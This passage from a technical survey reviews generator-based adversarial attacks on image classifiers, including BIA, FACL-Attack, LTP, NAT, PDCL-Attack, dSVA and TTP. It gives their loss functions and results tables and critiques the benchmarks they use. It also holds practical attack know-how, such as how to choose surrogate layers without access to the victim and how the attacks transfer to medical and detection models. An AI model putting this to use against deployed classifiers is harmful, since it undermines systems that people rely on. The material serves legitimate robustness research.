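For random normalisation, Zhang and colleagues drew $\sigma'$ from a normal distribution centred on 0.75, well above ImageNet's red-channel standard deviation of 0.229. A typical draw therefore cuts the contrast of the image and its perturbation to about 30% of normal, and the generator has to produce patterns that still disturb the surrogate's features at that strength. Ordinary augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) didn't help. With VGG-19 as surrogate, it weakened the attack, raising the victims' average accuracy on birds, cars and aircraft from 58.71% to 62.29%,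 whereas random normalisation lowered it to 47.78%.

The second addition, which Zhang and colleagues call domain-agnostic attention, deals with features that respond to the wrong part of an unfamiliar image. They found that one VGG-16 feature map picked out a bird correctly while another was badly off. Averaging all $C$ feature maps at the layer evens out such errors:

$$A^L = \frac{\big|\sum_{i} [f^L(x)]_i\big|}{C}$$

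This gives one weight for each position in the image. The weight multiplies the clean and perturbed features at that position before their cosine similarity is computed. Suppose a position on the bird has activations (4, 2, 0) in three maps and a background position has (0, 0, 3). Their weights are 2 and 1, so the features become (8, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The bird's share of the total squared activation rises from 69% to 90%, so the loss now depends mostly on the bird.

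### Results on seven other datasets

Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers for seven datasets. Four are coarse-grained, with broad categories and mostly tiny images. The other three are fine-grained and require the classifier to tell apart bird species, car models or aircraft variants. The table shows the victim's accuracy after the attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Each fine-grained figure is an average over three victims.

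| Victim's dataset | Classes | Image width | Clean | CDA | BIA | BIA + attention | BIA + random normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 | 93.8% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 | 74.3% | 32.4% | 22.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 96 | 77.6% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 67.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 32 | 96.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 88.0% |
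| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 200 | 448 | 86.9% | 67.7% | 47.9% | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 448 | 93.6% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 47.7% | 48.9% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 100 | 448 | 92.1% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 34.7% | 38.2% |

The gains over CDA are largest on birds, cars and aircraft, where plain BIA cuts average accuracy from 90.85% to 51.07% and adding attention lowers it to 40.65%. None of the attacks lowers accuracy much on STL-10 or SVHN, and 88% of the perturbed SVHN numbers are still classified correctly under the strongest attack shown here. These tables have no noise baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the small loss on those two datasets an attacker could cause with noise alone, without a surrogate.

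Adding random normalisation helps more on the coarse-grained datasets, while adding attention helps more on the fine-grained ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because the classifiers normalise their inputs differently. The fine-grained classifiers use ImageNet's values, but the coarse-grained ones use a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so training with varied normalisation helps the generator handle that mismatch.

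The choice of surrogate affects the results about as much as the choice of method. Against the fine-grained victim classifiers, plain BIA leaves an average accuracy of 58.71% with VGG-19 as surrogate and 29.23% with DenseNet-169. Adding attention to the DenseNet-169 generator lowers accuracy to 20.75%. CDA doesn't benefit from DenseNet-169 in the same way and still leaves 61.91%.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a generator against four surrogates at once (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) and reported a significant improvement over VGG-16 alone. Against SENet-154, one of the three fine-grained victims, switching from VGG-16 to all four lowered accuracy from 52.99% to 29.15% on birds, from 69.90% to 46.47% on cars and from 60.31% to 36.87% on aircraft. But a generator trained against DenseNet-169 alone lowered it to 29.29%, 44.46% and 27.84%. For plain BIA, the best single surrogate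 would have worked about as well as all four or better, although an attacker who can't test against the victim doesn't know which one that is.

Zhang and colleagues also trained generators on a smaller source domain, using 5,794 bird photographs and a bird classifier as the surrogate. With attention, the generator cut the average accuracy of ImageNet classifiers from 74.17% to 37.15%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 82% for every method, compared with 57.38% for plain BIA trained against an ImageNet VGG-16. The researchers concluded that attackers need a large and varied training set. That is likely, but the experiment changed both the surrogate and the images, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training set.

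### Frequency bands as a model of domain shift

In *FACL-Attack*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) built on BIA's loss and looked for differences between domains in the frequencies of images. A discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. Following work on classifiers that must generalise to new domains, they assumed that the lowest and highest frequencies vary most between domains, while the middle band carries more stable information, such as shape. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, they set the middle band between frequencies 7 and 112, which along one axis correspond to waves that repeat every 64 and every 4 pixels.

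The method uses this division twice. It first randomises half of the training images in each batch:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{DCT}^{-1}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x+\xi)\odot M\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8, and $M$ multiplies each low or high frequency by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01 and leaves the middle band unchanged. The generator then perturbs $\tilde{x}$ instead of the original image.

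The method also splits the clean and perturbed images into a middle-band version and a version with only low and high frequencies, and passes all of them through the surrogate. If $z_m$ and $z'_m$ are the clean and perturbed features for the middle band, and $z_{lh}$ and $z'_{lh}$ those for the rest, the extra loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{FACL}} = \cos(z_m, z'_m) - \cos(z_{lh}, z'_{lh})$$

Minimising this loss pushes the middle-band features apart and keeps the other features together, so the generator concentrates its perturbation on the band that should matter in every domain.

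Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, using VGG-16 as the surrogate, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The table shows the victims' accuracy after the attack and its standard deviation across seeds. The ImageNet column includes the surrogate.

| Training method | Birds, cars and aircraft | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| BIA's loss alone, retrained | 49.73 ± 1.18% | 24.20 ± 0.71% |
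| + frequency randomisation | 46.24 ± 0.21% | 20.28 ± 1.25% |
| + band contrast | 45.36 ± 0.38% | 20.70 ± 0.61% |
| + both | 44.05 ± 1.25% | 19.66 ± 0.67% |

Each part helps by itself, but using both is only 1.3 points better than using the contrast loss alone, a difference of about one standard deviation. The main ablation table uses BIA's published 51.07% as the baseline instead of the retrained 49.73%, which makes the total gain look like 7.0 points rather than 5.7.

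The evidence that the middle band is special is weaker. The method adds the noise $\xi$ before the transform, so the noise reaches all frequencies, including those that the randomisation is supposed to preserve. The random factors change a frequency by at most 1%, which is probably much less than the noise changes the weak high frequencies. In a supplementary test, randomising only the middle band, which should have been the wrong choice, gave 48.17%, against 46.24% for the intended design. The middle-band version was still slightly better than the retrained baseline, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian noise may be the reason.

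The main cross-domain comparison includes only plain BIA. Setting the results beside BIA's two variants changes the ranking. The figures are average accuracies on the same fine-grained victims:

| Surrogate | CDA | BIA | BIA + attention | BIA + random normalisation | FACL-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.94% | 51.07% | 40.65% | 43.17% | 44.05% |
| VGG-19 | 63.64% | 58.71% | 42.68% | 47.78% | 47.86% |
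| DenseNet-169 | 61.91% | 29.23% | 20.75% | 27.72% | 19.05% |

FACL-Attack beats plain BIA with every surrogate, but BIA with attention beats FACL-Attack with the two VGG surrogates. The supplement reports the VGG-16 comparison. It also shows that FACL-Attack and attention work together (38.46%), while adding random normalisation to FACL-Attack makes it much worse (50.06%). Yang and colleagues think the two methods' ways of simulating a new domain conflict with each other.

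### What the victim datasets leave untested

The bird, car and aircraft classifiers were all trained with the method introduced in *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2019). The method shuffles small regions of each training image so that the classifier has to rely on local detail. Chen and colleagues started from ResNet-50 and VGG-16 networks already trained on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-50, SENet-154 and SE-ResNet-101, and the last two were presumably also trained on ImageNet first.

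A bird classifier fine-tuned from an ImageNet model has new classes, but it starts with ImageNet features, and BIA learns to disrupt such features in the surrogate. Strong transfer may therefore depend more on how much of the original network survives fine-tuning than on how well perturbations transfer between unrelated domains. Attacking bird classifiers trained from random weights alongside the fine-tuned ones would separate these two explanations. The split-ImageNet test by Naseer and colleagues did train from scratch, but it used only ImageNet data. The existing results still matter in practice, because fine-tuning an ImageNet model is a standard way to build a specialised classifier.

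The subjects also aren't very different from ImageNet's. ImageNet has many classes of birds, cars and aircraft, and the fine-grained datasets split these into narrower classes. SVHN's subjects are the furthest from ImageNet's, and the attacks did little there. The benchmark has no medical scans or satellite images, so it tests none of the specialised domains where an attacker would be least likely to have data.

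The fine-grained victims are also all convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues attacked vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, only on ImageNet. A generator trained against VGG-16 cut the accuracy of the transformer ViT-B/16 from 79.56% to 65.21%, and that of ResNet-50 from 74.61% to 19.72%. The attack might be even less effective against a transformer that classifies birds, since that model would differ from the surrogate in both architecture and task.

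Another weakness is that researchers chose their settings using results that a real attacker, with no access to the victim, couldn't obtain. Zhang and colleagues picked normalisation values after comparing results on the victim datasets, and Yang and colleagues picked the noise level and random factors that gave the best cross-domain results. Both groups fixed their choices using one surrogate and then tried others, which gives some protection against overfitting to the surrogate but not to the three fine-grained datasets.

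Later papers still use them. *AIM* (2025) and many of its competitors train against VGG-16 and attack the same three. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) tests on both coarse-grained and fine-grained sets and finds that using the surrogate's self-attention doesn't help on the coarse-grained ones, much as Zhang and colleagues found with their own attention module. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses all seven datasets even for targeted attacks.

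Because so many papers use the same benchmark, small gains are hard to interpret unless the baselines are complete. *NAT* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 40.94% on the fine-grained victims with a single attempt per image, compared with 50.9% for BIA, and about 3.5 points lower than FACL-Attack. The BIA figure is close to that of the plain version with VGG-16 as surrogate. If *NAT* used the same surrogate, its single-attempt result is no better than the 40.65% that BIA with attention reached three years earlier. *NAT* lowers accuracy to 17.97% with ten attempts per image and 12.38% with forty, but this requires submitting several versions of an image to the victim, which BIA's threat model rules out.

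## What is gained by attacking a surrogate's intermediate features?

An attacker can train a generator to disturb a middle layer of the surrogate instead of its class scores, as BIA does. With convolutional surrogates, this typically adds about ten percentage points to the fooling rate on unseen ImageNet classifiers, and more when the training images or the surrogate come from another domain. Later methods also use extra pretrained models, such as the image-text model CLIP or transformers trained without labels, which usually help less. With an ordinary transformer as the surrogate, however, the older class-score loss did far better than BIA's feature loss.

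### Why the middle layers

A classifier's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features below it, using weights specific to that model. Suppose two classifiers detect the same two textures in a photograph of a tiger, with strengths $a = b = 4$. The "tiger" score exceeds the highest score for any other class by $2a + b - 6$ in the first model and $a + 2b - 6$ in the second, so both margins are 6. A perturbation that removes only the first texture lowers the first model's margin to −2, so it misclassifies the image, but the second model's margin is still 2, so it classifies the image correctly. Removing both textures lowers both margins to −6. A loss on the first model's scores can therefore reward a perturbation that doesn't fool the second model, while a loss on the features rewards removing both textures.

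Attacking intermediate features was uncommon when *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* came out in 2018, since most attacks worked on a network's final output. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Nakka and Salzmann applied the idea to generators, in a method later papers call LTP. They generated images that strongly activate individual filters in several networks. The first layers responded to colours and edges, the last to whole objects, and the middle ones to textures that looked alike across networks. In their experiments, disturbing the first layers took a larger perturbation budget, and disturbing the last worked well on the surrogate but transferred badly.

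Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores the similarity of two layers from 0 to 1, with a high score when both treat the same images as alike. A middle layer of DenseNet-121 scored 0.75 with a middle layer of VGG-16 and 0.76 with one of ResNet-152, but an earlier pair of layers in DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 scored 0.83. Middle layers are therefore not the most similar in every pair of networks, and the case for attacking them also depends on how easily a small perturbation can disturb them.

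### LTP step by step

LTP keeps CDA's generator, its projection into the budget and its frozen surrogate, and changes the loss. For each training image, the surrogate computes the feature map $f_l$ at one chosen layer $l$, once for the clean image $x$ and once for the perturbed image $x'$. The generator learns to maximise

$$L_{\mathrm{feat}} = \|f_l(x) - f_l(x')\|_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared differences over every channel and position. Like BIA's cosine, the loss needs no labels, but it also rewards changes of scale: doubling the features (3, 1) counts as a squared distance of 10.

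Nakka and Salzmann trained their generators for one epoch on ImageNet, or for ten epochs on paintings or comics. With ResNet and DenseNet surrogates, they typically started with a budget of 4 for the first 2,000 steps. The table shows which layer they attacked in each surrogate and the average fooling rate on four unseen ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 10.

| Surrogate | Layer | GAP | CDA | LTP |
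|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | conv4-1 | 55.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| SqueezeNet | fire10 | 62.6% | 66.3% | 83.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | denseblock8 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-152 | layer3 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Inception-v3 | mixed6b | 88.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |

Each row uses the same surrogate and training images, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss fairly well. LTP's gain over CDA ranges from under 3 points with Inception-v3 to almost 17 with SqueezeNet. LTP is only slightly weaker on the surrogate itself. On VGG-16, for example, its fooling rate is 99.3%, compared with 99.8% for CDA.

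The advantage grows as the attacker's data moves away from the victim's. These averages cover unseen victims only. (The paper's own averages for comics, paintings and X-rays with ImageNet surrogates include the surrogate, which makes them look higher.)

| Training images | Surrogate trained on | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Comics | ImageNet | 75.8% | 88.6% |
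| Paintings | ImageNet | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| X-rays | ImageNet | 37.2% | 56.7% |
| Comics | X-rays | 51.9% | 70.3% |
| X-rays | X-rays | 34.5% | 60.4% |

The last row is the case in which CDA barely beat random noise on some victims. LTP clearly beats it, even though neither the generator nor the surrogate was trained on the victim's classes. However, developers of medical classifiers often start from ImageNet weights. If the X-ray network did, its middle layers may still hold many ImageNet features, which would help a feature loss more than a loss on pneumonia scores. GAP's older loss also beat CDA's relativistic loss with this surrogate, by 59.0% to 50.0% on average, so the relativistic loss seems to lose its advantage there.

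The perturbations also transfer to another task, object detection. At a budget of 16, LTP generators trained on ImageNet cut four detectors' mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detection, from 62.7 to 9.3 on average. CDA cut it to 14.4.

### One channel at a time

Squaring the differences means that one channel shifting by 10 counts as much as a hundred channels shifting by 1. This may be why whole-layer losses concentrate on few channels. When Nakka and Alahi examined an LTP generator for *NAT* (2025), about 424 of the 512 channels in the attacked layer had hardly moved. Their remedy is to train a separate generator for each channel, which they call a neuron. The loss is LTP's, restricted to channel $j$:

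$$L_j = \|f_l^{\,j}(x) - f_l^{\,j}(x')\|_2^2$$

Training all 512 generators in full would take too much computing time, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one for about 15 minutes on 3% of ImageNet, or roughly 128 hours in total. They ranked the generators by fooling rate on a second classifier, DenseNet-121, and fully trained the best 40. The surrogate was VGG-16 and the layer was conv4-1, as in LTP. The table shows average fooling rates on 41 ImageNet classifiers at a perturbation budget of 10.

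| Victims | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, 1 try | NAT, 10 tries | NAT, 40 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

Across all 41 victim models, a single NAT generator beats LTP by about 14 points, but the gain is uneven. On the plain transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, NAT reaches about 18%, slightly below BIA.

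The per-victim results suggest that most of this gain comes from picking a good channel. The generator for channel 241 produces a pattern much like LTP's, and its average fooling rate on twelve of the convolutional victims is 68.1%, compared with 70.6% for LTP. So narrowing the loss to one channel doesn't help by itself. The generator for channel 250, which ranked first on DenseNet-121 and is used for NAT's single-try results, averages 84.0% on the same twelve victims.

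That ranking also used DenseNet-121, which was not used in LTP's generator training and is one of the 41 victims. If the attacker ranks the channels on VGG-16 alone, channel 329 comes first, and its average on the twelve victims is 79.0%. By this estimate, the attacker can get about eight points of the gain with only the surrogate, and another five by also ranking on a second classifier.

An attacker with more tries submits images from several generators and succeeds if any of them changes the victim's label. The tries fail on many of the same images. If ten generators each fooled a quarter of the images independently, at least one would succeed on 94% of them, but against transformers at least one succeeds on 44.9%. The comparison also favours NAT, because the baselines get one try each. A fairer test would give LTP ten tries too, perhaps with generators trained on different layers or surrogates.

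### Adding CLIP to the training loop

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images to place a picture and its caption near each other in a shared feature space. A text such as "a photo of a tiger" can therefore represent tigers in many styles of image. GAMA, a 2022 method designed for pictures with several objects, was the first to use CLIP to train perturbation generators. It contrasts the surrogate's features for the perturbed image with CLIP's features for the clean image and for text that doesn't match the clean image. This requires the two models' features to have the same length, so GAMA can only use surrogate layers with 512 channels.

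Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, kept the two feature spaces apart. Their method, PDCL-Attack, comes from the same team as FACL-Attack and has two training stages. In the first, they replace the words "a photo of a" with 16 learned vectors, tuned on 16 images per class so that CLIP classifies ImageNet better. This raises its accuracy from 66.7% to 71.9%. In the second, they train the generator to minimise

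$$L = \cos\big(f_l(x'), f_l(x)\big) + \|\phi' - \tau'\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\ 1 - \|\phi' - \tau\|_2\big)^2$$

The first term is BIA's loss on the surrogate. In the others, $\phi'$ is CLIP's feature vector for the perturbed image, $\tau$ is the text vector for its true class, and $\tau'$ is the text vector least similar to the clean image among 16 randomly drawn classes. The second term pulls $\phi'$ towards $\tau'$, and the third pushes it away from $\tau$.

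The third term may have little effect. All the vectors have length 1, so the term falls to zero once the cosine between $\phi'$ and $\tau$ drops below 0.5. CLIP usually gives matching images and captions a cosine of only about 0.3. At that value the term is zero from the start, and the pull towards the wrong text drives the attack.

The results below show the accuracy of eight unseen ImageNet classifiers under attack, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

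| Victim | Clean | CDA | LTP | BIA | GAMA | PDCL-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% | 25.4% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.3% | 51.1% | 39.9% | 43.0% | 43.2% | 38.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.2% | 38.9% | 23.4% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.8% | 42.7% | 25.5% | 32.4% | 30.8% | 29.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.2% | 54.0% | 41.3% | 41.2% | 35.1% | 33.0% |
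| MNasNet | 66.5% | 33.1% | 45.3% | 34.3% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.6% | 68.7% | 72.4% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 76.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Average | 75.6% | 49.9% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 40.9% | 38.6% |

LTP's squared distance and BIA's cosine perform almost equally well, so the choice of distance matters much less than the switch to attacking intermediate features. PDCL-Attack's lead on the transformers is small, although CLIP's image encoder is a ViT-B/16.

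In the ablation, replacing CDA's class-score loss with BIA's feature loss lowers the victims' average accuracy by 6.9 points on ImageNet and by 18.9 points on the fine-grained bird, car and aircraft classifiers. Adding CLIP lowers it by a further 4.3 and 7.2 points, so the feature loss accounts for about three fifths of the total reduction on ImageNet and nearly three quarters on the fine-grained classifiers. The learned prompt contributes more to CLIP's gain than the redesigned loss does. On ImageNet, the redesigned loss with a hand-written prompt lowers accuracy from GAMA's 40.91% to 40.35%, and the learned prompt then lowers it to 38.60%. On the fine-grained classifiers, the two steps lower accuracy by 1.9 and 2.8 points. However, the prompt's gain on ImageNet is not much larger than the spread between runs. Three runs of the full method gave 38.60%, 39.51% and 40.06%, and the main table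 uses the lowest.

The ablation doesn't show whether CLIP in particular is needed, because it has no control that replaces CLIP with a second ordinary classifier. Less demanding changes do as well or better. With the same surrogate, PDCL-Attack reduces accuracy on the fine-grained victims to 43.91%. That matches FACL-Attack and is about three points worse than BIA with its attention module, neither of which uses CLIP. Replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 helps plain BIA far more than CLIP does. CLIP also raises training time from about 12 hours to 33, and PDCL-Attack needs a class label for every training image.

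Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate. The feature losses lost their advantage on ImageNet victims, where average accuracy was 28.2% under CDA, 27.7% under BIA and 30.7% under LTP. PDCL-Attack lowered it to 23.6%. Nakka and Salzmann had found a gain of more than 13 points with the closely related DenseNet-121. Yang and colleagues re-implemented LTP with BIA's generator, which may explain part of the difference. The feature losses kept a very large advantage on the fine-grained victims, so they seem to help most reliably when the victim's classes differ from the surrogate's.

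### Transformers trained without labels

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* presents dSVA, a method that replaces the supervised surrogate with two self-supervised ones, which learned from images without labels. DINO trains a student network to match a teacher network that receives another view of the same image, while MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to fill in hidden patches. Earlier work suggests that DINO captures overall shape and MAE captures local texture, so the researchers expected perturbations that disturb both to transfer better.

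dSVA trains its generator against two ViT-B/16 transformers, DINO and MAE. A transformer represents each image patch as a vector, called a token, and each layer computes a query, a key and a value from it. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the second token's value is passed to the first. dSVA uses DINO's keys and MAE's queries at the next-to-last layer, rather than the layer's final output. It weights each patch by the attention it receives, and trains the generator to lower the cosine similarity between the weighted features of the clean and perturbed images. The two networks' losses count equally. The weights also include a constant factor of 100, which should have no effect, because scaling both sets of features leaves their cosine unchanged.

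dSVA was compared with CDA and BIA generators trained against several surrogates, including an ordinary supervised ViT-B/16. Fooling rates were measured at a budget of 10 and averaged separately over six convolutional victims and six others (five transformers or transformer hybrids and an MLP-Mixer).

| Surrogate | Method | Convolutional victims | Other victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | CDA | 85.9% | 42.8% |
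| DenseNet-169 | BIA | 83.9% | 25.6% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | CDA | 84.7% | 66.5% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | BIA | 34.5% | 17.8% |
| DINO | dSVA | 78.8% | 51.4% |
| MAE | dSVA | 83.4% | 49.5% |
| DINO and MAE | dSVA | 91.7% | 67.3% |

The combined version of dSVA is the strongest attack overall, but the table doesn't show that attacking features is better in itself than attacking class scores. CDA's class-score loss, applied to one supervised transformer, beats both single-model versions of dSVA and nearly equals the combined version on the non-convolutional victims. BIA's feature loss fails badly on the same transformer. The layer or the kind of feature may be the cause, since the best choice for a convolutional network may not suit a transformer.

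Using both networks adds 13.7 points to the average of the two single-model versions. This gain comes from a second pretrained model, and there is no matching test in which CDA attacks two classifiers. The ablation of self-supervision is better controlled. Under dSVA's loss, DINO and MAE each beat a supervised transformer on every victim. Attention weighting helps DINO and MAE but hurts the supervised transformer and occasionally the combined attack. The layer's full output is always the weakest feature to attack, especially for MAE.

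Self-supervised surrogates may improve transfer even without a feature loss. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022), a study of iterative attacks, compared supervised and DINO transformers and found that self-supervision increased transfer both to and from ResNet-50. If the same holds for generators, part of dSVA's gain over supervised surrogates comes from using DINO and MAE, regardless of the loss.

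### Choosing a layer without the victim

An attack's fooling rate on the surrogate is a poor guide to how well it transfers, since attacks on the last layers fool the surrogate well but transfer badly. Nearly all of NAT's 512 lightly trained generators had high fooling rates on VGG-16, the surrogate, but on DenseNet-121 some were clearly better than others.

A more useful way to test a layer is to attack a second public classifier that stands in for the victim. Nakka and Salzmann trained generators against about five layers of each surrogate, using 10,000 images for each layer, and compared them on five classifiers. The best layer for a given surrogate was almost always the same across victims, including object detectors. The one exception they describe was VGG-16 with ImageNet training images, where a slightly deeper layer worked better against detectors. If that pattern holds, an attacker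 can pick a layer using one held-out model and reuse it against others. The search also takes little compute, because fooling rates levelled off at around 5,000 training images.

The rule has limits, since all five classifiers were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In BIA's tests, deep layers worked better for ImageNet victims and shallower ones for other domains, so a surrogate should resemble the expected victim in its task as well as its architecture. The surrogate's training data matters too. For the X-ray network, Nakka and Salzmann attacked position 12, although position 8 was best in the ImageNet version of the same architecture. With DINO and MAE, transfer rose with depth up to the next-to-last layer and dropped at the last one, so an attacker who switches from a convolutional surrogate to a transformer should search for the best layer again.

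Published transfer results for intermediate-feature attacks may be somewhat optimistic because some attack settings were tuned on the test victims. The layer, feature type and weighting in dSVA were chosen by average transfer to its test victims, and the layer search for PDCL-Attack used its two victim benchmarks. An attacker who copies those settings benefits from the tuning if the real victim resembles the test victims. For an unfamiliar victim, a safer test is to choose the layer on one group of public models and measure transfer on a separate group.

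## How can a generator steer an unseen model towards one chosen class?

Most of the attacks described so far succeed if the victim returns any wrong label. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong label, and a generator trained only to raise the target class's score on the surrogate often fails to produce it on other models. Two later methods do much better. Transferable targeted perturbations (TTP), from 2021, trains the generator to make perturbed images produce the same surrogate outputs as real photographs of the target class. Minimizing maximum model discrepancy (M3D), from 2022, trains the generator against two surrogates that are continually trained to disagree. With VGG19-BN (VGG-19 with batch normalisation) as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, the success rate is 16% for CDA, 46% for TTP and 79% for M3D. M3D comes with a theorem about the victim's error, but it guarantees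 very little in practice.

### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took 100 ImageNet photographs that five classifiers all labelled correctly and built adversarial images on each classifier in turn. The untargeted images transferred easily, and the other classifier labelled only 5% to 39% of them correctly, depending on the pair of networks. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than a budget of 16 allows. Targeted images made with the same kinds of attack almost never kept their target label on another network. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports a mean expected targeted transfer rate of 0.02, and no starting image in its experiment had a rate above 0.6.

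Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones partly because only one of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels counts as a success. Suppose the target class is "fire engine" and the victim model gives a photograph of a dog the logits 10 for "dog", 6 for "wolf" and 1 for "fire engine". A perturbation computed on another model lowers "dog" to 5, leaves "wolf" at 6 and raises "fire engine" to 4. The victim now classifies the image as "wolf", so the perturbation succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one, even though it raised the target's logit.

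Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks point in nearly orthogonal directions, while their decision boundaries align well. A direction that moves an image towards "fire engine" on the surrogate may therefore do little to move it towards "fire engine" on the victim. An untargeted attack can still succeed, because it only has to move the image out of the region of the true class.

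Cross-entropy also slows a targeted attack near the end, when its gradient becomes weak. In an untargeted attack, this happens at the start. Once the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 99%, the gradient on the target logit is only −0.01 and the attack nearly stops improving, although it may need to be much stronger to succeed on the unseen model. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) identifies these shrinking gradients as one of two defects in targeted attacks. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) maximise the target logit directly, which keeps the gradient on that logit constant.

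Targeted transfer also depends more than untargeted transfer on how similar the source and victim models are. Untargeted attacks usually do better against weaker victims. But according to the code page for *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, targeted perturbations trained against ResNet-152 transfer better to ResNet-50 than to the smaller and weaker ResNet-18. A size difference reduces targeted transfer whether the victim is the larger or the smaller model, for iterative attacks as well as generators.

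### TTP: copying the outputs of real images

GAP and CDA target a class by raising the surrogate's probability for it. Naseer and colleagues argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that this ties the generator to the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ from model to model. Their method, TTP, therefore guides the generator with photographs of the target class.

It also slightly changes CDA's projection by first smoothing the generator's raw output with a fixed 3×3 Gaussian blur. Because the blur comes before the projection, it can't push the perturbation over the budget. In one dimension, with blur weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, raw outputs of 150, 90 and 150 average to 120 at the middle pixel. If the original pixel there is also 120, the perturbation at that pixel disappears. With the same original pixel, a solid patch of 150s stays at 150 after the blur, and the projection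 then lowers it to 136 for a budget of 16. The generator therefore gains little from patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next, and has to rely on broader shapes.

The main loss compares the surrogate's outputs for perturbed images with its outputs for real ones. Let $p'_{ij}$ be the probability of class $j$ that the surrogate gives the $i$-th perturbed image in a batch of $N$, and $q_{ij}$ the probability it gives the $i$-th real photograph of the target class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and TTP adds up both directions because they differ:

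$$L = D_{KL}(P'\|Q) + D_{KL}(Q\|P'), \qquad D_{KL}(P'\|Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} p'_{ij}\log\frac{p'_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

An invented example with three classes shows how this differs from cross-entropy. The target class is "fire engine", and the top row gives the surrogate's probabilities for a real photograph of a fire engine.

| Image | Dog | Fire engine | Pickup truck | Cross-entropy | Two-way KL |
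|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fire engine | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | | |
| Perturbed dog, early in training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.88 |
| Perturbed dog, version A | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Perturbed dog, version B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Perturbed dog, version C | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

For the early image, $D_{KL}(P'\|Q)$ is 1.16, mostly because the surrogate still assigns probability to "dog", which it hardly does for the real photograph of a fire engine. $D_{KL}(Q\|P')$ is 0.72, mostly because the perturbed image gets too little probability on "fire engine". Cross-entropy scores versions A and B equally and version C best, since C has the highest target probability. The two-way KL is lowest for B, the only version for which the surrogate assigns a small probability to "pickup truck", as it does for the real fire engine. The hope is that this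 resemblance comes from features that other classifiers also use, while a very high target probability could come from a quirk of the surrogate.

Naseer and colleagues say that TTP doesn't need class-boundary information, but when the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the loss compares its 1,000 class scores. They also call the method distribution matching, but the formula pairs each perturbed image with a randomly drawn real photograph of the target class. Over many batches, every source image is paired with every target photograph, so the output that minimises the average KL is the same for all source images, a compromise between the real photographs' outputs. In effect, the KL term trains the generator towards a soft label for the target class rather than towards the variety among that class's photographs.

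### Augmented copies and neighbours

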